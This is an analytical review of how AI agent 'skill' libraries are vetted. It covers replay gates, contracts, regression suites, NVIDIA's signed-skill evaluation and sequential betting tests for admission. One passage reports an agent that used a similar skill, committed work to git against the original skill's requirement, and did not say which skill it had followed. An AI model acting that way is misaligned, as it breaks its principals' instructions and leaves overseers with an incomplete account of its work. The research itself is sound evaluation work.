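A skill may work as intended and still need more access than the operator wants to give it. SkillsVote therefore has an agent with read-only tools go through the whole folder and write a profile of what the skill needs and may change. The profile covers these points, among others:

- whether the skill only reads, writes in the task's own folder, or may change the wider system
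- whether it works offline, needs the internet, or needs a private account or password
- which special privileges, command-line tools and other settings it assumes

The profile also includes ratings of the skill's quality and of how easily someone could build an objective test for it. The agent reads scripts and reference files too, so it can find a dependency that SKILL.md doesn't mention. Each skill requires a full agent session, compared with a single call for a model judge.

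The profile describes a skill's expected effects, which may differ from its actual ones. Its categories also suit programming better than office work. The refund skill and a skill that only looks up orders through the same private account would both count as needing a private account. The levels for writing and for outside access do not distinguish reading an order from paying out money, the difference that matters most to the shop.

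Passing these checks did not make a skill useful either. From more than 1.68 million collected skills, Liu, Yang and colleagues selected about 10,000 that had a valid format, were not duplicates, passed the quality review and came from GitHub repositories with over 1,000 stars. A separate model call then chose skills from this library for each task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which test work at a command line, the library raised two models' scores by 3.7 and 4.0 points and lowered the strongest model's by 1.7. On 731 software engineering tasks, it lowered two models' scores by 3.4 and 2.3 points and raised the third's by 1.5. The experiment did not test an unfiltered public library, so the filter may still have prevented larger losses.

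### Contracts

A contract states in checkable form what must be true before, during and after a skill's use. *ContractSkill* (2026) uses contracts for agents that operate websites. Each skill has preconditions, postconditions and recovery instructions, and every step includes a statement of what the page should show afterwards. A program checks these statements against the page's address, text and form entries without calling a model. *Skill-V* (2026) adds required steps and forbidden behaviour. It keeps these rules separate from the description of the skill's purpose, so the system can correct the conditions under which a skill applies without changing that purpose.

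For the refund skill, the shop could require that the order arrived within the last 30 days and that no one has refunded it before. It could also forbid a second payment and require that the amount equal the price of the damaged item. Such a contract covers several dangers that Zep's citation checks would miss, but someone has to think of the conditions. If a model derives the contract from the lamp trace, it may omit the date limit just as the skill did. Many skills may have no contract. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the lack of any check on a skill's result a "validation gap", and *Skill-V* allows a skill to guide the agent while its executable rules are still missing.

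The main drawback of a contract is upkeep. *Harnessing Agent Skills* describes a trade-off in which weak criteria give little assurance, while rigid ones may reject valid behaviour and take a lot of work to maintain. A contract that requires a refund to the customer's card would block a correct refund to a gift card. When the shop shortens its claim period, an employee has to change the contract as well as the skill. Before admission, a gate can compare the contract only with recorded or simulated cases, so much of the contract's value depends on checks while the skill runs.

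*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, a machine-checkable proof that a skill's behaviour stays within its declared capabilities. This is difficult because a model may follow the same text differently each time. The work builds on an earlier scheme with four levels of verification, in which the highest level, formal proof, was described as "aspirational". Even a complete proof would leave most of the shop's questions unanswered. For example, a skill with permission to make payments could pay the wrong customer without exceeding its declared capabilities.

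### Zep's benchmark results

Chalef and colleagues tested skills that had gone through Zep's own checks. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted every task in three benchmarks, which covered customer support for a bank, programming with simulated apps, and office operations under written policies. Zep wrote skills from the runs that the benchmarks' checkers had confirmed, and admitted those skills automatically. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at two or three levels of reasoning effort. Scores were higher with the skills in all 26 combinations of model, effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

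| Benchmark | Tasks | Pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 | Lift for GPT-6 Luna | Lift for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Lift for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (banking) | 97 | 57.2% | 5.2 to 8.5 | 8.5 to 15.5 | 6.4 to 8.8 |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 147 | 97.3% | 5.2 to 18.8 | 5.2 to 6.8 | 4.5 to 5.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office operations) | 625 | 52.8% | 9.1 to 10.2 | 10.1 to 11.4 | 8.4 to 8.6 |

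On the banking tasks, four of the eight gains remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most of the improvement came from tasks that Opus had solved. Banking tasks it solved in all four attempts gained 17.0 points, while those it never solved gained 0.6. The skills thus seem to have passed on working procedures, but mainly for tasks already seen. Some of the banking gain may simply have come from the tool names in the skills, which an agent otherwise has to find in the bank's documents.

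The best evidence on new tasks comes from a smaller experiment on ALFWorld's household tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own runs on training games, then played games set in new rooms. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when the prompt gave every game the same solved example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of task.

None of these results measures the value of the checks. The main experiments compared only Zep's skills with no skills. They didn't include skills written by the same models without the evidence rules, the scanners or the Curator, so the gain can't be credited to those checks. Unchecked skills might have done worse, equally well, or better if the checks rejected useful drafts. Chalef and colleagues don't report how many drafts each check rejected, and their token counts exclude the tokens used to write and check the skills.

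The checks admitted at least one wrong procedure. Two variants of an AppWorld task used opposite rules, one for items "liked and downloaded" and the other for items "liked or downloaded". Zep merged the two procedures and kept only one of the rules. Two of the nine combinations of model and effort then did worse on that group of tasks with skills than without. A successful run supported the rule that Zep kept, so a check for supporting evidence might not expose the error. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, skills turned 73 to 94 tasks from mostly failed to mostly passed in each combination, and 14 to 32 from mostly passed to mostly failed.

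The SkillsVote experiments come closer to testing an evidence rule. In one experiment, Liu, Yang and colleagues replaced the system's rules for changing the library with a single prompt telling the agent to turn its completed run into a skill. Across three models and two benchmarks, the full system raised scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points over having no skills, while the single-prompt version ranged from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.6. The full system did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. This fits the idea that evidence rules keep bad skills out, but the two versions also differed in how they wrote and edited skills. Some of the margins are also tiny. The smallest, 0.3 points, is about two tasks out of 731.

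## Testing a skill by running tasks with and without it

The most direct way to test a skill is to have an agent use it. In a paired replay, the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the skill, while the model, tools, data and grading stay the same. The test also needs a rule for how much improvement is enough to accept the skill. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), which revises skills for medical agents, runs every validation task three times with each version and adopts a revision only if its average score is higher. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) tests a skill on up to four matching tasks and admits it if there is any gain, but rejects it if no task matches.

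Many systems skip this test. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods for improving skills, and at least three save an update without checking whether the agent does better with it. *Skill-V* gives an idea of the risk. When its check against recorded evidence was switched off, 9 of the 46 revised contracts it kept had become worse on at least one measure.

An average can hide tasks that a skill made worse. When the refund skill raised the shop's correct tickets from 12 to 15 out of 20, it may have fixed three tickets and broken none, or fixed six and broken three. *The Regression Tax* (2026) therefore counts both fixed and broken tasks, and defines lift as the number fixed minus the number broken, divided by the total number of tasks. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) measured 103 skills on 15 tasks and found that over 90% of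 the skills helped on some tasks and hurt on others, though some of that variation is probably noise.

### Three tiers and two gates

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, a replay gate developed at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The gate sorts skills into three trust tiers. A new skill starts as Cold, so the system stores it but the agent cannot see it. A skill that does no harm on its own becomes Warm, but the agent still doesn't use it. A skill that also improves the agent's results alongside other skills becomes Hot, and the system adds it to the agent's prompt.

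The two gates correspond to two kinds of harm. Let M be the current library and R(A, τ) the agent's success rate on task τ with the set of skills A. The gain from adding A to the library is

g(A, τ) = R(M ∪ A, τ) − R(M, τ).

A skill s does individual harm on a task τ if g({s}, τ) is negative. Two skills a and b do combined harm if neither lowers the success rate alone but g({a, b}, τ) is negative. For example, the shop might have one skill that refunds damaged goods and another that ships a replacement. Either one resolves the lamp customer's complaint, but an agent with both may refund the €40 and also ship a new lamp.

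At the first gate, from Cold to Warm, a candidate skill must pass three checks that Shang and colleagues call critics. The schema critic is a program that checks for missing or malformed header fields. The replay critic runs the agent on held-out tasks with and without the candidate, and passes the candidate if the overall success rate is no lower with it. The semantic critic is a single model call that checks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.

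The second gate, from Warm to Hot, selects a set of skills that work well together. Fifteen Warm skills can form 32,768 sets, too many to test, so the system builds one set greedily. It starts with an empty set, adds the skill that raises the measured success rate most, and repeats until no remaining skill raises it. Each measurement averages three replays of the held-out tasks. This method can avoid combining two skills that clash, but because it adds one skill at a time, it can miss two that help only as a pair.

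Of the first two critics, only the schema critic works without model calls. The other replays tasks, and although a program grades the replays, the agent being replayed is a model that produces every command. Shang and colleagues nevertheless count both critics as free of model calls and say the gate takes little compute. In the first round, an attempt with the gated library used 0.77 million tokens on average. If the 14 held-out tasks are similar, replaying all of them once for one candidate takes about 11 million tokens. Shang and colleagues say the second gate requires up to 14 further sets of replays per round. Each set replays 14 tasks three times, for a total of up to 588 agent runs.

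### How often a useless skill passes

The replay critic accepts a candidate that does "no worse" than the current library. Shang and colleagues chose this lenient rule because the measurement is noisy and because a skill that seems to make no difference on its own may help when combined with others. The rule does little to keep out useless skills, as a short calculation shows.

Let X be the number of held-out tasks the agent passes with a useless skill, and Y the number without it. The skill changes nothing, so X and Y have the same distribution, and X is as likely to be above Y as below it. The candidate also passes when they tie. Therefore

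P(pass) = P(X ≥ Y) = ½ + ½ P(X = Y),

which is never less than one half. If the agent has a 50% chance on each of 14 tasks, a tie has a probability of 15%, and the useless skill passes 57% of the time. If the agent always passes or always fails ten of the tasks and only four can go either way, ties are more common and the figure rises to 64%.

Repeating the tasks hardly helps. With three attempts at each task, the useless skill still passes 54% of the time, compared with 57% for a single attempt, because extra runs only make ties rarer. Requiring a strict improvement, as *MedSkill-E²* does, would lower the single-attempt figure to 43%. A moderately harmful skill, which cuts the true success rate from 50% to 40%, still passes the lenient rule more than a third of the time. To keep such skills out, a gate must require a margin of improvement and use far more runs. The sequential exams that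 Chettupalli and Dingari ran took between 44 and 600 paired task variants.

The second gate does require an improvement, but it picks the best of up to 15 noisy scores. If all 15 candidates were useless, the score without any of them would be the highest of the 16 only about once in 16 trials, or slightly more often with ties, so the greedy search would nearly always find a skill that seems to help. The search also reuses the first gate's 14 tasks in every round, which favors skills that happen to suit those tasks.

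### The Terminal-Bench 2 experiment

Shang and colleagues tested the system on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which they divided by difficulty into 50 for learning skills, 14 for the gates and 25 for a final test. The model Hy3 ran the agent and wrote the skills. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted every learning task three times and wrote new skills from the traces. One version of the system admitted every new skill, and another used the gates. A baseline with three general, handwritten skills passed 46% of the learning tasks.

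| Round | Pass rate, ungated | Skills, ungated | Pass rate, gated | Skills, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The ungated library helped at first but then lost most of its benefit, while results with the gated library improved in every round. The gap was largest on the 17 hard tasks, where the ungated agent finished at 35% and the gated agent at 59%. In the last round, the gated agent also used fewer tokens per attempt than the ungated one (0.94 million against 1.19 million), though the baseline used only 0.35 million.

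These are the tasks the skills came from, so the table partly measures how well each library helps the agent repeat old work. Shang and colleagues call the figures an optimistic upper bound. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence bands are about 30 points wide and overlap in the middle rounds, and the ungated fall from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks. Shang and colleagues argue from the shapes of the two curves, which they believe chance could not produce with 50 tasks. A steady rise over five rounds is unlikely by chance, since only one of the 120 possible orders of five numbers rises throughout. But 14 of the 120 orders, about 12%, rise to a peak and then fall, so the ungated curve is much weaker evidence.

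The ungated library may even have peaked in round 2, with 68 skills, instead of round 3, with 105. The published totals for those rounds are 60% and 62%, but the results for easy, medium and hard tasks add up to 62% and 60%. In every other row, these results add up to the published total.

Removing one part of the gate at a time gave these results on the learning tasks in round 5:

| Version | Pass rate | Skills |
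|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% | 37 |
| Without the schema critic | 70% | 37 |
| Without the replay critic | 62% | 45 |
| Without the semantic critic | 68% | 40 |
| Without the greedy selection | 64% | 58 |

Replay and greedy selection, the two parts that run the agent, seem to matter most. Shang and colleagues also conclude that each critic catches mostly different skills. These totals cannot establish this because the differences for the schema and semantic critics are one and two tasks out of 50. The loss without greedy selection fits their explanation that skills can do harm in combination, but a longer prompt could also explain it.

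### Results on new tasks

On the 25 final test tasks, Hy3 passed 32% with the handwritten skills and 44% with the gated library. The gain on these new tasks was 12 points, or three tasks, compared with 26 points on the learning tasks. Four other models used the same library without further learning and gained 8 to 16 points each. All five models improved, but each gain amounts to two to four tasks from the same set of 25.

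The test shows that the gated skills help, but it had no ungated arm, so it can't show whether the gate itself helps. A second benchmark, InterCode NL2Bash, includes that comparison. Its tasks ask the agent to turn a written request into a single shell command. Across 200 tasks, the pass rate was 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with all 179 ungated skills and 69.0% with the 37 gated ones. On these unfamiliar tasks, the agent passed seven more with the gated skills than with the ungated ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ungated library still improved on the handwritten skills by 8 points. Shang and colleagues suggest that short tasks give faulty skills less opportunity to do damage.

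### Descendants and incomplete cleanup

Shang and colleagues argue that deleting faulty skills comes too late to fix a library that has gotten worse, because the agent wrote later skills with the faulty ones in its context. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program git led to two more, one for merging and one for rebasing. After the team removed the original, both later skills stayed in the library, and the agent failed four of the seven git tasks in the test set.

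They tested cleanup on the ungated library from round 5, which had lost 12.3 points since its peak. Removing eight faulty skills recovered 1.7 points. Removing their descendants as well recovered 6.7 points in total, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. Finding the descendants required records of which skills had influenced which, and existing libraries do not keep them. These gains are small too, since with 150 attempts per measurement, 1.7 points is two or three extra passes and 6.7 points is ten.

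An operator with a copy of the library from round 3 could restore it, because skills are text and the model's weights never changed. Shang and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the contamination irreversible and say that no later operation can restore the earlier state. Restoring the copy would discard any good skills written since, and it would help only if the operator noticed the decline. The experiment does suggest that deleting individual skills may not be enough, and that a library should record which skills were in context when the agent wrote each new one.

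Other studies support parts of this account. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 20 families of related tasks and revise their skills after each task. From reading the traces, they report that once an agent saved a wrong skill, later tasks in the family often inherited the mistake. Models differed more in how well they repaired bad skills than in how well they wrote new ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) measured the immediate effect of faulty skills on 30 tasks in simulated apps. Agents succeeded on 23% of tasks without skills, 40% with useful skills and 20% with faulty skills of the same scope. The experiment did not track skills later derived from the faulty ones, so the small direct loss is weak evidence of how much damage could build up over several rounds.

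### Too many skills, or too many bad ones

A library of 179 skills may perform worse than one of 37 simply because it is larger, even if none of the descendant skills are faulty. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) expanded small sets of skills known to help into a library of 202. Performance fell by up to 21%, mainly because agents chose the wrong skill more often. The effect of the longer context was indistinguishable from zero. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), however, found almost no change in performance when agents moved from skills chosen for the task to a growing library.

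*SkillFlow* also gives mixed evidence on whether smaller skill libraries work better. Claude Opus 4.6 ended each family with about one skill on average and scored 8.4 points higher than it did without skills, while Qwen-Coder-Next accumulated more than five and scored 0.6 points lower. But GPT-5.3 Codex also kept about one skill per family and lost 6.0 points, so a small library can still contain the wrong skill.

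Shang and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by testing 37 skills drawn at random from the ungated library. If those had done as well as the 37 gated skills, the benefit would have come from having fewer skills, and a limit on library size would be a gate that takes much less work.

### Losses that a pass rate misses

Running the same tasks with and without a skill detects only the effects that the grader measures. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 312 pairs of harmless skills for the same job in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three models. Adding the similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. The share of tasks completed did not fall, so a grader that measured only completion would have missed the change.

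Users could still get work that broke the original skill's requirements. In one run, the original skill required the agent to save a note without committing anything to git, but the agent used the similar skill, committed the work and did not mention which skill it had followed. A grader that checked only for the note would have passed this run as well as one that followed the original skill. For each pair, Yan and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent met requirements that appeared in the original skill but not in the similar one. The share it met was 9.4 percentage points lower when it opened the similar skill first.

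The same thing could happen at the shop. Its own refund skill might require an employee's approval above €100, while a downloaded one pays at once. Both skills would refund every customer correctly in replay, so the shop would miss the difference unless it also graded whether the agent had asked for approval.

### Requiring a gain without regressions

*FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and develops skills from wrong answers. A model suggests why an answer failed, a text search checks the explanation against the filings, and a second model call decides on the cause. When the same kind of error recurs often enough, the system drafts or revises a short skill with conditions for when it applies.

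The system promotes the skill only if all of these conditions hold:

- The share of correct answers rises on target cases, which are questions with the error the skill should fix.
- No answer in a protected suite changes from correct to anything else.
- The skill never activates on negative controls, which are questions outside its scope.

For the refund skill, the target cases would be complaints about damaged goods, and the protected suite would hold tickets that the agent already handles well. A negative control could be a customer asking when a parcel will arrive. Such a rule would catch a skill that does better on recent purchases but breaks gift-card refunds, as long as the protected suite included a gift-card refund. The number of cases is again a weakness, because a skill that breaks 1% of previously correct answers would pass 90 protected cases about 40% of the time.

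In a twelve-round study, the system learned from 300 questions, used 120 others as a protected suite to check for regressions, and monitored its progress on another 200. It promoted 6 of 33 proposed skills. Five proposals failed because they caused a total of seven regressions on the protected suite, and most of the other rejected proposals were redundant, not useful enough or based on too few errors. One of the five was an instruction to break complicated questions into parts. It improved results on the target cases but also made the agent split up simple questions, which misdirected its search. On the monitoring questions, the number of answers that were not fully correct fell from 40 (20.0%) to 25 (12.5%). After later replacements and one retirement, four skills remained active, with a combined length of 347 tokens.

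Ma and colleagues caution that they also changed how the system diagnosed errors and selected skills during those rounds, so they cannot attribute the fall to the skills alone. The system was supposed to send high-risk and unclear proposals to a financial expert, but none was available, and it passed that step by default.

A separate experiment tested the gate by removing the protected suite. Promoted skills then gained more on their own target cases, but the system admitted three regressions. On 114 in-house questions, it scored 4.32 on a five-point scale without the suite and 4.55 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.05 to 0.41. On two public benchmarks the differences were 0.11 and 0.09, and both intervals included zero. This is still better evidence for a gate than the Tencent learning curve, because both versions drew on the same pool of past errors and answered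 the same questions. However, the records were incomplete, so Ma and colleagues could not confirm that none of those questions had also served as learning material.

### NVIDIA's evaluation of signed skills

The chipmaker NVIDIA uses paired runs in its process for publishing skills for its own products. When it launched the programme in May 2026, NVIDIA said evaluation would be the next layer. By August it had released SkillEvaluator, an open-source tool with three stages. The first scans the skill for security problems, personal data and format errors, the second looks for overlap with skills already in the catalogue, and the third runs agents in a sandbox with and without the skill. The company then signs the skill's folder. NVIDIA explains that the signature shows that the published skill is the one that was reviewed, not that the skill is useful.

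The skill's developers have to supply the tasks. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* asks them to include negative cases, in which the agent should not use the skill. According to NVIDIA's *Tier 3* guide, the number of runs is cases × agents × attempts × 2, so ten cases with two agents and one attempt each take 40 runs. A model grades the transcripts for security, correctness, effectiveness, efficiency and whether the agent loads the skill at the right time.

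In August, NVIDIA reported results for more than 300 skills, each tested in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex. With the skill, average scores on a 100-point scale rose from 46 to 87 for correctness, from 39 to 78 for effectiveness, and from 97 to 98 for security. These are average grades, so the gains are not directly comparable with differences in pass rates. NVIDIA tested 85% of the skills with only one attempt per task and reported no confidence intervals. The averages also cover only published skills, on tasks written to match them. Large gains are plausible because the skills describe NVIDIA's own software, which a general model may know little about, but the average gain for individual products ranged from about 2 points to 46.

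The publication rule is looser than these averages suggest, because a skill passes if every graded dimension reaches the required score for at least one agent. The publication guide treats the measured change as diagnostic, so a useless skill could pass on easy tasks that the agent already does well without it. NVIDIA's *Reports & Results* does set thresholds for the change, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of at least 0.05 counts as a pass for that measure, and a loss of 0.05 or more fails the overall live test. With ten cases and one attempt at each, a single answer that changes from 0 to 1 moves the average by 0.10, enough to cross either threshold.

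## How much evidence is needed to admit a skill

The refund skill's gain of three tickets out of 20 could be luck, and a gate in daily use creates many chances for a lucky result. The agent keeps drafting new skills, the operator can check the results after every ticket and stop when they look good, and whoever wrote a rejected skill can edit a few words and try again. Chettupalli and Dingari therefore treat admission as a statistical test that a registry repeats many times, and work out how much evidence each decision requires. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) describes self-editing agents similarly. An agent that keeps every change that raised its score on a small set of tasks is in effect running hundreds of tests on the same noisy data, without correcting for the number of tests, and accepting every positive result.

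### Four requirements

Chettupalli and Dingari ask four things of a rule for admitting skills:

- If a skill does not help, its chance of admission stays below a fixed limit, such as 5%, no matter when the examiner stops the test.
- Across the whole library and over time, the expected share of useless skills among all admissions stays below the limit. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate.
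- An author can submit any number of versions of a skill, and the chance that a useless version ever gets in still stays below the limit.
- An outsider can check from published records that the examiner fixed the tasks after receiving the skill, kept to the announced stopping rule and based the decision on the recorded results.

Older methods handle early stopping, large numbers of tests and repeated attempts separately. A registry needs to handle all three at once, so the proposed gate combines existing statistical tools.

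### Task variants nobody has seen

In an exam, the agent attempts variants of a task with and without the skill. A program called a generator turns random numbers into these variants, and an automatic checker grades the results. For the refund skill, the generator might pick a price, a payment method, the number of days since delivery and any earlier refund. The checker would compare the agent's payment with the returns policy.

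The variants have to be new, because a skill could otherwise contain the answers. The registry first records a fingerprint of the skill, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. The examiner then picks a secret number and publishes that number's fingerprint along with the rules of the exam. Later, a public randomness service releases an unpredictable number, and the registry's software combines it with the secret number to generate the variants. This prevents the author from fitting the skill to the variants and the examiner from picking variants that favour a particular result.

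After the exam, the examiner reveals the secret. Anyone can then regenerate the tasks, regrade the recorded results and recompute the decision. This took 0.05 seconds on a laptop for an exam with 600 variants, because the agent does not have to run again. The records cannot prove that the stated model produced the results, and the scheme fails if the examiner leaks the secret. A shop that tests skills only for its own use does not need public records, but it must still keep the test tickets away from the agent that writes the skills.

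### The betting test

For each variant i, the agent makes r attempts with the skill and r without it, and the checker gives each attempt a score Y between 0 and 1. The paired difference is

D_i = (1/r) × (sum of Y with the skill − sum of Y without it).

When the agent makes one pass-or-fail attempt with the skill and one without, D_i is 1 for a win (it passes only with the skill), −1 for a loss (it passes only without) and 0 for a tie. The skill's lift, written as a fraction, is the average of D_i over everything the generator can produce. The null hypothesis is that the skill does not help, or more exactly, that the expected value of the next D_i, given everything that has happened in the exam so far, is never above a margin δ. Chettupalli and Dingari usually set δ to zero.

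The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every variant that the skill will help. To keep the arithmetic simple, let X_i = (1 + D_i)/2, so that a loss counts 0, a tie ½ and a win 1. The null mean is m₀ = (1 + δ)/2, or ½ when the margin is zero. After n variants the gambler's wealth is

K_n = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m₀)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m₀)) × … × (1 + λ_n(X_n − m₀)).

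The gambler chooses the bet size λ_i before seeing the result of variant i and keeps it between 0 and 1/m₀, so wealth cannot fall below zero. The gate admits the skill as soon as the wealth K_n reaches 1/α, where α is the error limit. For a 5% limit, this threshold is 20.

This rule bounds false admissions because nobody can expect to profit from these bets if the skill is useless. The expected value of X_i − m₀ is then zero or negative, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, and reaches it with probability p, those successes contribute at least 20p to the expected wealth. So 20p cannot exceed 1, and p is at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces it to the problem of a gambler who starts with one unit and tries to win a casino's entire capital. The argument holds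 for any stopping time, so the examiner may watch every result as it comes in.

With a fixed bet of 1 and a null mean of ½, a win multiplies wealth by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight straight wins are enough to pass because they bring wealth to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. One loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so eleven wins with two losses barely pass, at 21.6. Shawn's test for self-edits uses the same two multipliers.

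The shop's 20 tickets fall far short of this. If the refund skill fixed three tickets and broke none, the gambler's wealth is 3.4. If it fixed six and broke three, the lift is the same 15 points, but the wealth is only 1.4. If those rates continued, the shop would need about 53 tickets in the first case and about 170 in the second. A smaller bet works better for a skill that both fixes and breaks tasks. A bet of ⅔ would cut the 170 tickets to about 120. Since nobody knows the best bet in advance, Chettupalli and Dingari recommend dividing the starting wealth among many bet sizes and adding up the results, in which case seven straight wins are enough.

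A conventional test with a fixed number of tasks requires less evidence. If the examiner checks the results only once, five wins and no losses are significant at 5%, because a fair coin lands heads five times in a row only once in 32 tries. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind to skill edits. An edit passes with eight wins and no losses but fails with five wins and three losses. In the betting test, five wins and three losses leave the gambler with 0.95, slightly less than at the start.

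The exam also needs a way to stop early when a skill is useless. A second gambler bets that the lift is below 5 points, and the exam rejects the skill if that gambler wins enough. In simulations, this cut the average number of variants used on a useless skill from 570 to 362. It cannot cause false admissions, because it can only end an exam with a rejection. But it will often reject a skill with a real lift of two or three points.

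### Early looks and outdated baselines

Chettupalli and Dingari simulated exams of up to 600 variants, in which the agent passed 33.9% of tasks without a skill, the average in SkillsBench. They compared the betting test with a t-test, the usual test of whether an average difference is above zero, and with a 95% confidence interval. The table gives the share of useless skills that each method admitted.

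| Rule | Useless skills admitted | With an outdated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| t-test, once after 137 variants | 4.9% | 65.4% |
| t-test, re-checked after every variant | 32.0% | 98.7% |
| 95% interval, re-checked every ten variants | 18.1% | 96.8% |
| Betting test, many bet sizes | 2.7% | 66.3% |

The t-test's stated error rate holds when the examiner uses the test once, at the planned point. In simulation, an examiner who re-checked it after each variant and stopped at the first good result admitted between 20.0% and 34.5% of useless skills, depending on the simulation's assumptions. The betting test admitted less than 3.5% of useless skills throughout.

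The last column shows the error caused by comparing new skills with old results, which no choice of test can fix. An operator can halve the number of runs by storing the results without a skill and reusing them for every candidate. In the simulation, the provider improved the model after those results were stored, by enough to raise a 50% chance of passing to 62%. Only the runs with the skill benefited, so the provider's improvement looked like an effect of the skill, and every rule admitted between 65% and 99% of useless skills. Running both sides of the comparison at the same time avoids this error.

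To have an 80% chance of admitting a skill with a lift of 10 points, the fixed t-test needs 137 variants and the betting test 148 on average. For a 95% chance, the betting test needs fewer, 167 against 239, because it can stop as soon as there is enough evidence to admit the skill. The betting test takes longer on useless skills, which are the majority in many libraries. In the 80% design, it needs 227 variants for them, against 137 for the t-test. Wald's older sequential test needs only 96 variants at a 10-point lift, but it works only for single pass-or-fail attempts and requires the examiner to specify the expected effect beforehand.

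### Many candidates

Even if each exam limits a useless skill's chance of passing to 5%, useless skills can make up more than 5% of the library. When nearly all candidates are useless, the few that pass can outnumber the good ones. In a simulated library modelled on SWE-Skills-Bench, where 94% of candidates had no effect, 35% of the skills that passed the betting test were useless.

To control that share, the gate uses a method called e-LOND, which sets the error limit for exam number t before the exam begins:

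α_t = α × γ_t × (R + 1).

Here R is the number of skills admitted so far, and the weights γ_t shrink as t grows and add up to no more than 1. Each exam makes the gate stricter, and each admission relaxes it a little, because one mistake is a smaller share of a larger library. With the weights that Chettupalli and Dingari chose, the first exam requires a wealth of about 46. The hundredth exam, after ten admissions, requires about 6,600, or 22 straight wins at a bet of 1 instead of eight. In the simulated library, the share of useless skills fell to about zero, but admitting each truly helpful skill took 23,702 agent runs instead of 12,956.

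The registry cannot correct for the size of the library after the exams are over. If every exam stops at a wealth of 20, all the skills that pass have roughly the same modest evidence, and a later correction rejects nearly all of them. In the simulations, it rejected all of them.

A strict gate also rejects some useful skills. With a cap of 600 variants, the gate rejected 28% of skills with a 10-point lift when their first version arrived around the fiftieth exam, and 45% when it arrived around the two-thousandth. Shawn tried a comparable correction on an agent's own edits and dropped it because it sometimes missed the one real improvement. When candidates arrive in batches and their test results are independent, the registry can use a less cautious method. In simulation, this method admitted 91% of helpful skills, compared with 81% for e-LOND, but 1.7% of its admissions were useless, compared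 with 0.1% for e-LOND.

### Repeated attempts at the same skill

Each resubmission gives a skill another chance to pass by luck. A useless skill has a just under 3% chance of passing a single betting exam, but its chance of passing at least once rises to 12.7% over five attempts and 42.4% over 20.

The gate therefore limits the total chance of admitting a useless version to 5% across all versions of a skill, and allots part of that 5% to each attempt. The first attempt gets 2.2%, the second 0.7%, the third 0.4%, and later attempts get ever smaller portions. The limit holds whatever the author learns from earlier rejections. In the simulation, 20 resubmissions succeeded 2.4% of the time. *SGM* (2025) and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) apply the same idea to an agent's successive edits of itself.

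This protection also means that honest authors need more evidence, because a smaller error limit raises the threshold. The last column below is for a typical helpful skill from SkillsBench. Without the protection, that skill needs about 49 variants if the gambler knows the best bet.

| Attempt | Wealth needed | Straight wins at a bet of 1 | Extra variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without the protection | 20 | 8 | 0 |
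| 1st | 46 | 10 | 14 |
| 2nd | 139 | 13 | 32 |
| 10th | 1,800 | 19 | 74 |
| 20th | 5,500 | 22 | 93 |

The number of wins needed grows more slowly than the threshold because each win multiplies the wealth. Two more wins in a row more than double the wealth, so a threshold 275 times as high takes less than three times as many wins.

Some of this extra evidence is unavoidable. The registry has to divide the budget among attempts before it knows which one will bring the good version. If authors always succeeded on the first try, it could assign the whole budget to that attempt and require no extra evidence. The harder it is to predict the number of attempts, the more thinly it must spread the budget. Chettupalli and Dingari prove that the minimum extra evidence depends on the entropy of that number, a standard measure of unpredictability. For authors who need three attempts on average, the minimum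 is about 31 extra variants, and Chettupalli and Dingari's own schedule requires 35. The proof covers only gates that fix the rules of every attempt in advance.

The question matters little in a busy registry, because the gate applies the stricter of the library's limit and the skill's limit, and after the first 50 exams the library's limit was stricter in more than 99% of cases. Failed versions use more runs than the protection does. In one simulated setting, an author's useless versions used 758 variants on average, compared with 470 for the helpful one.

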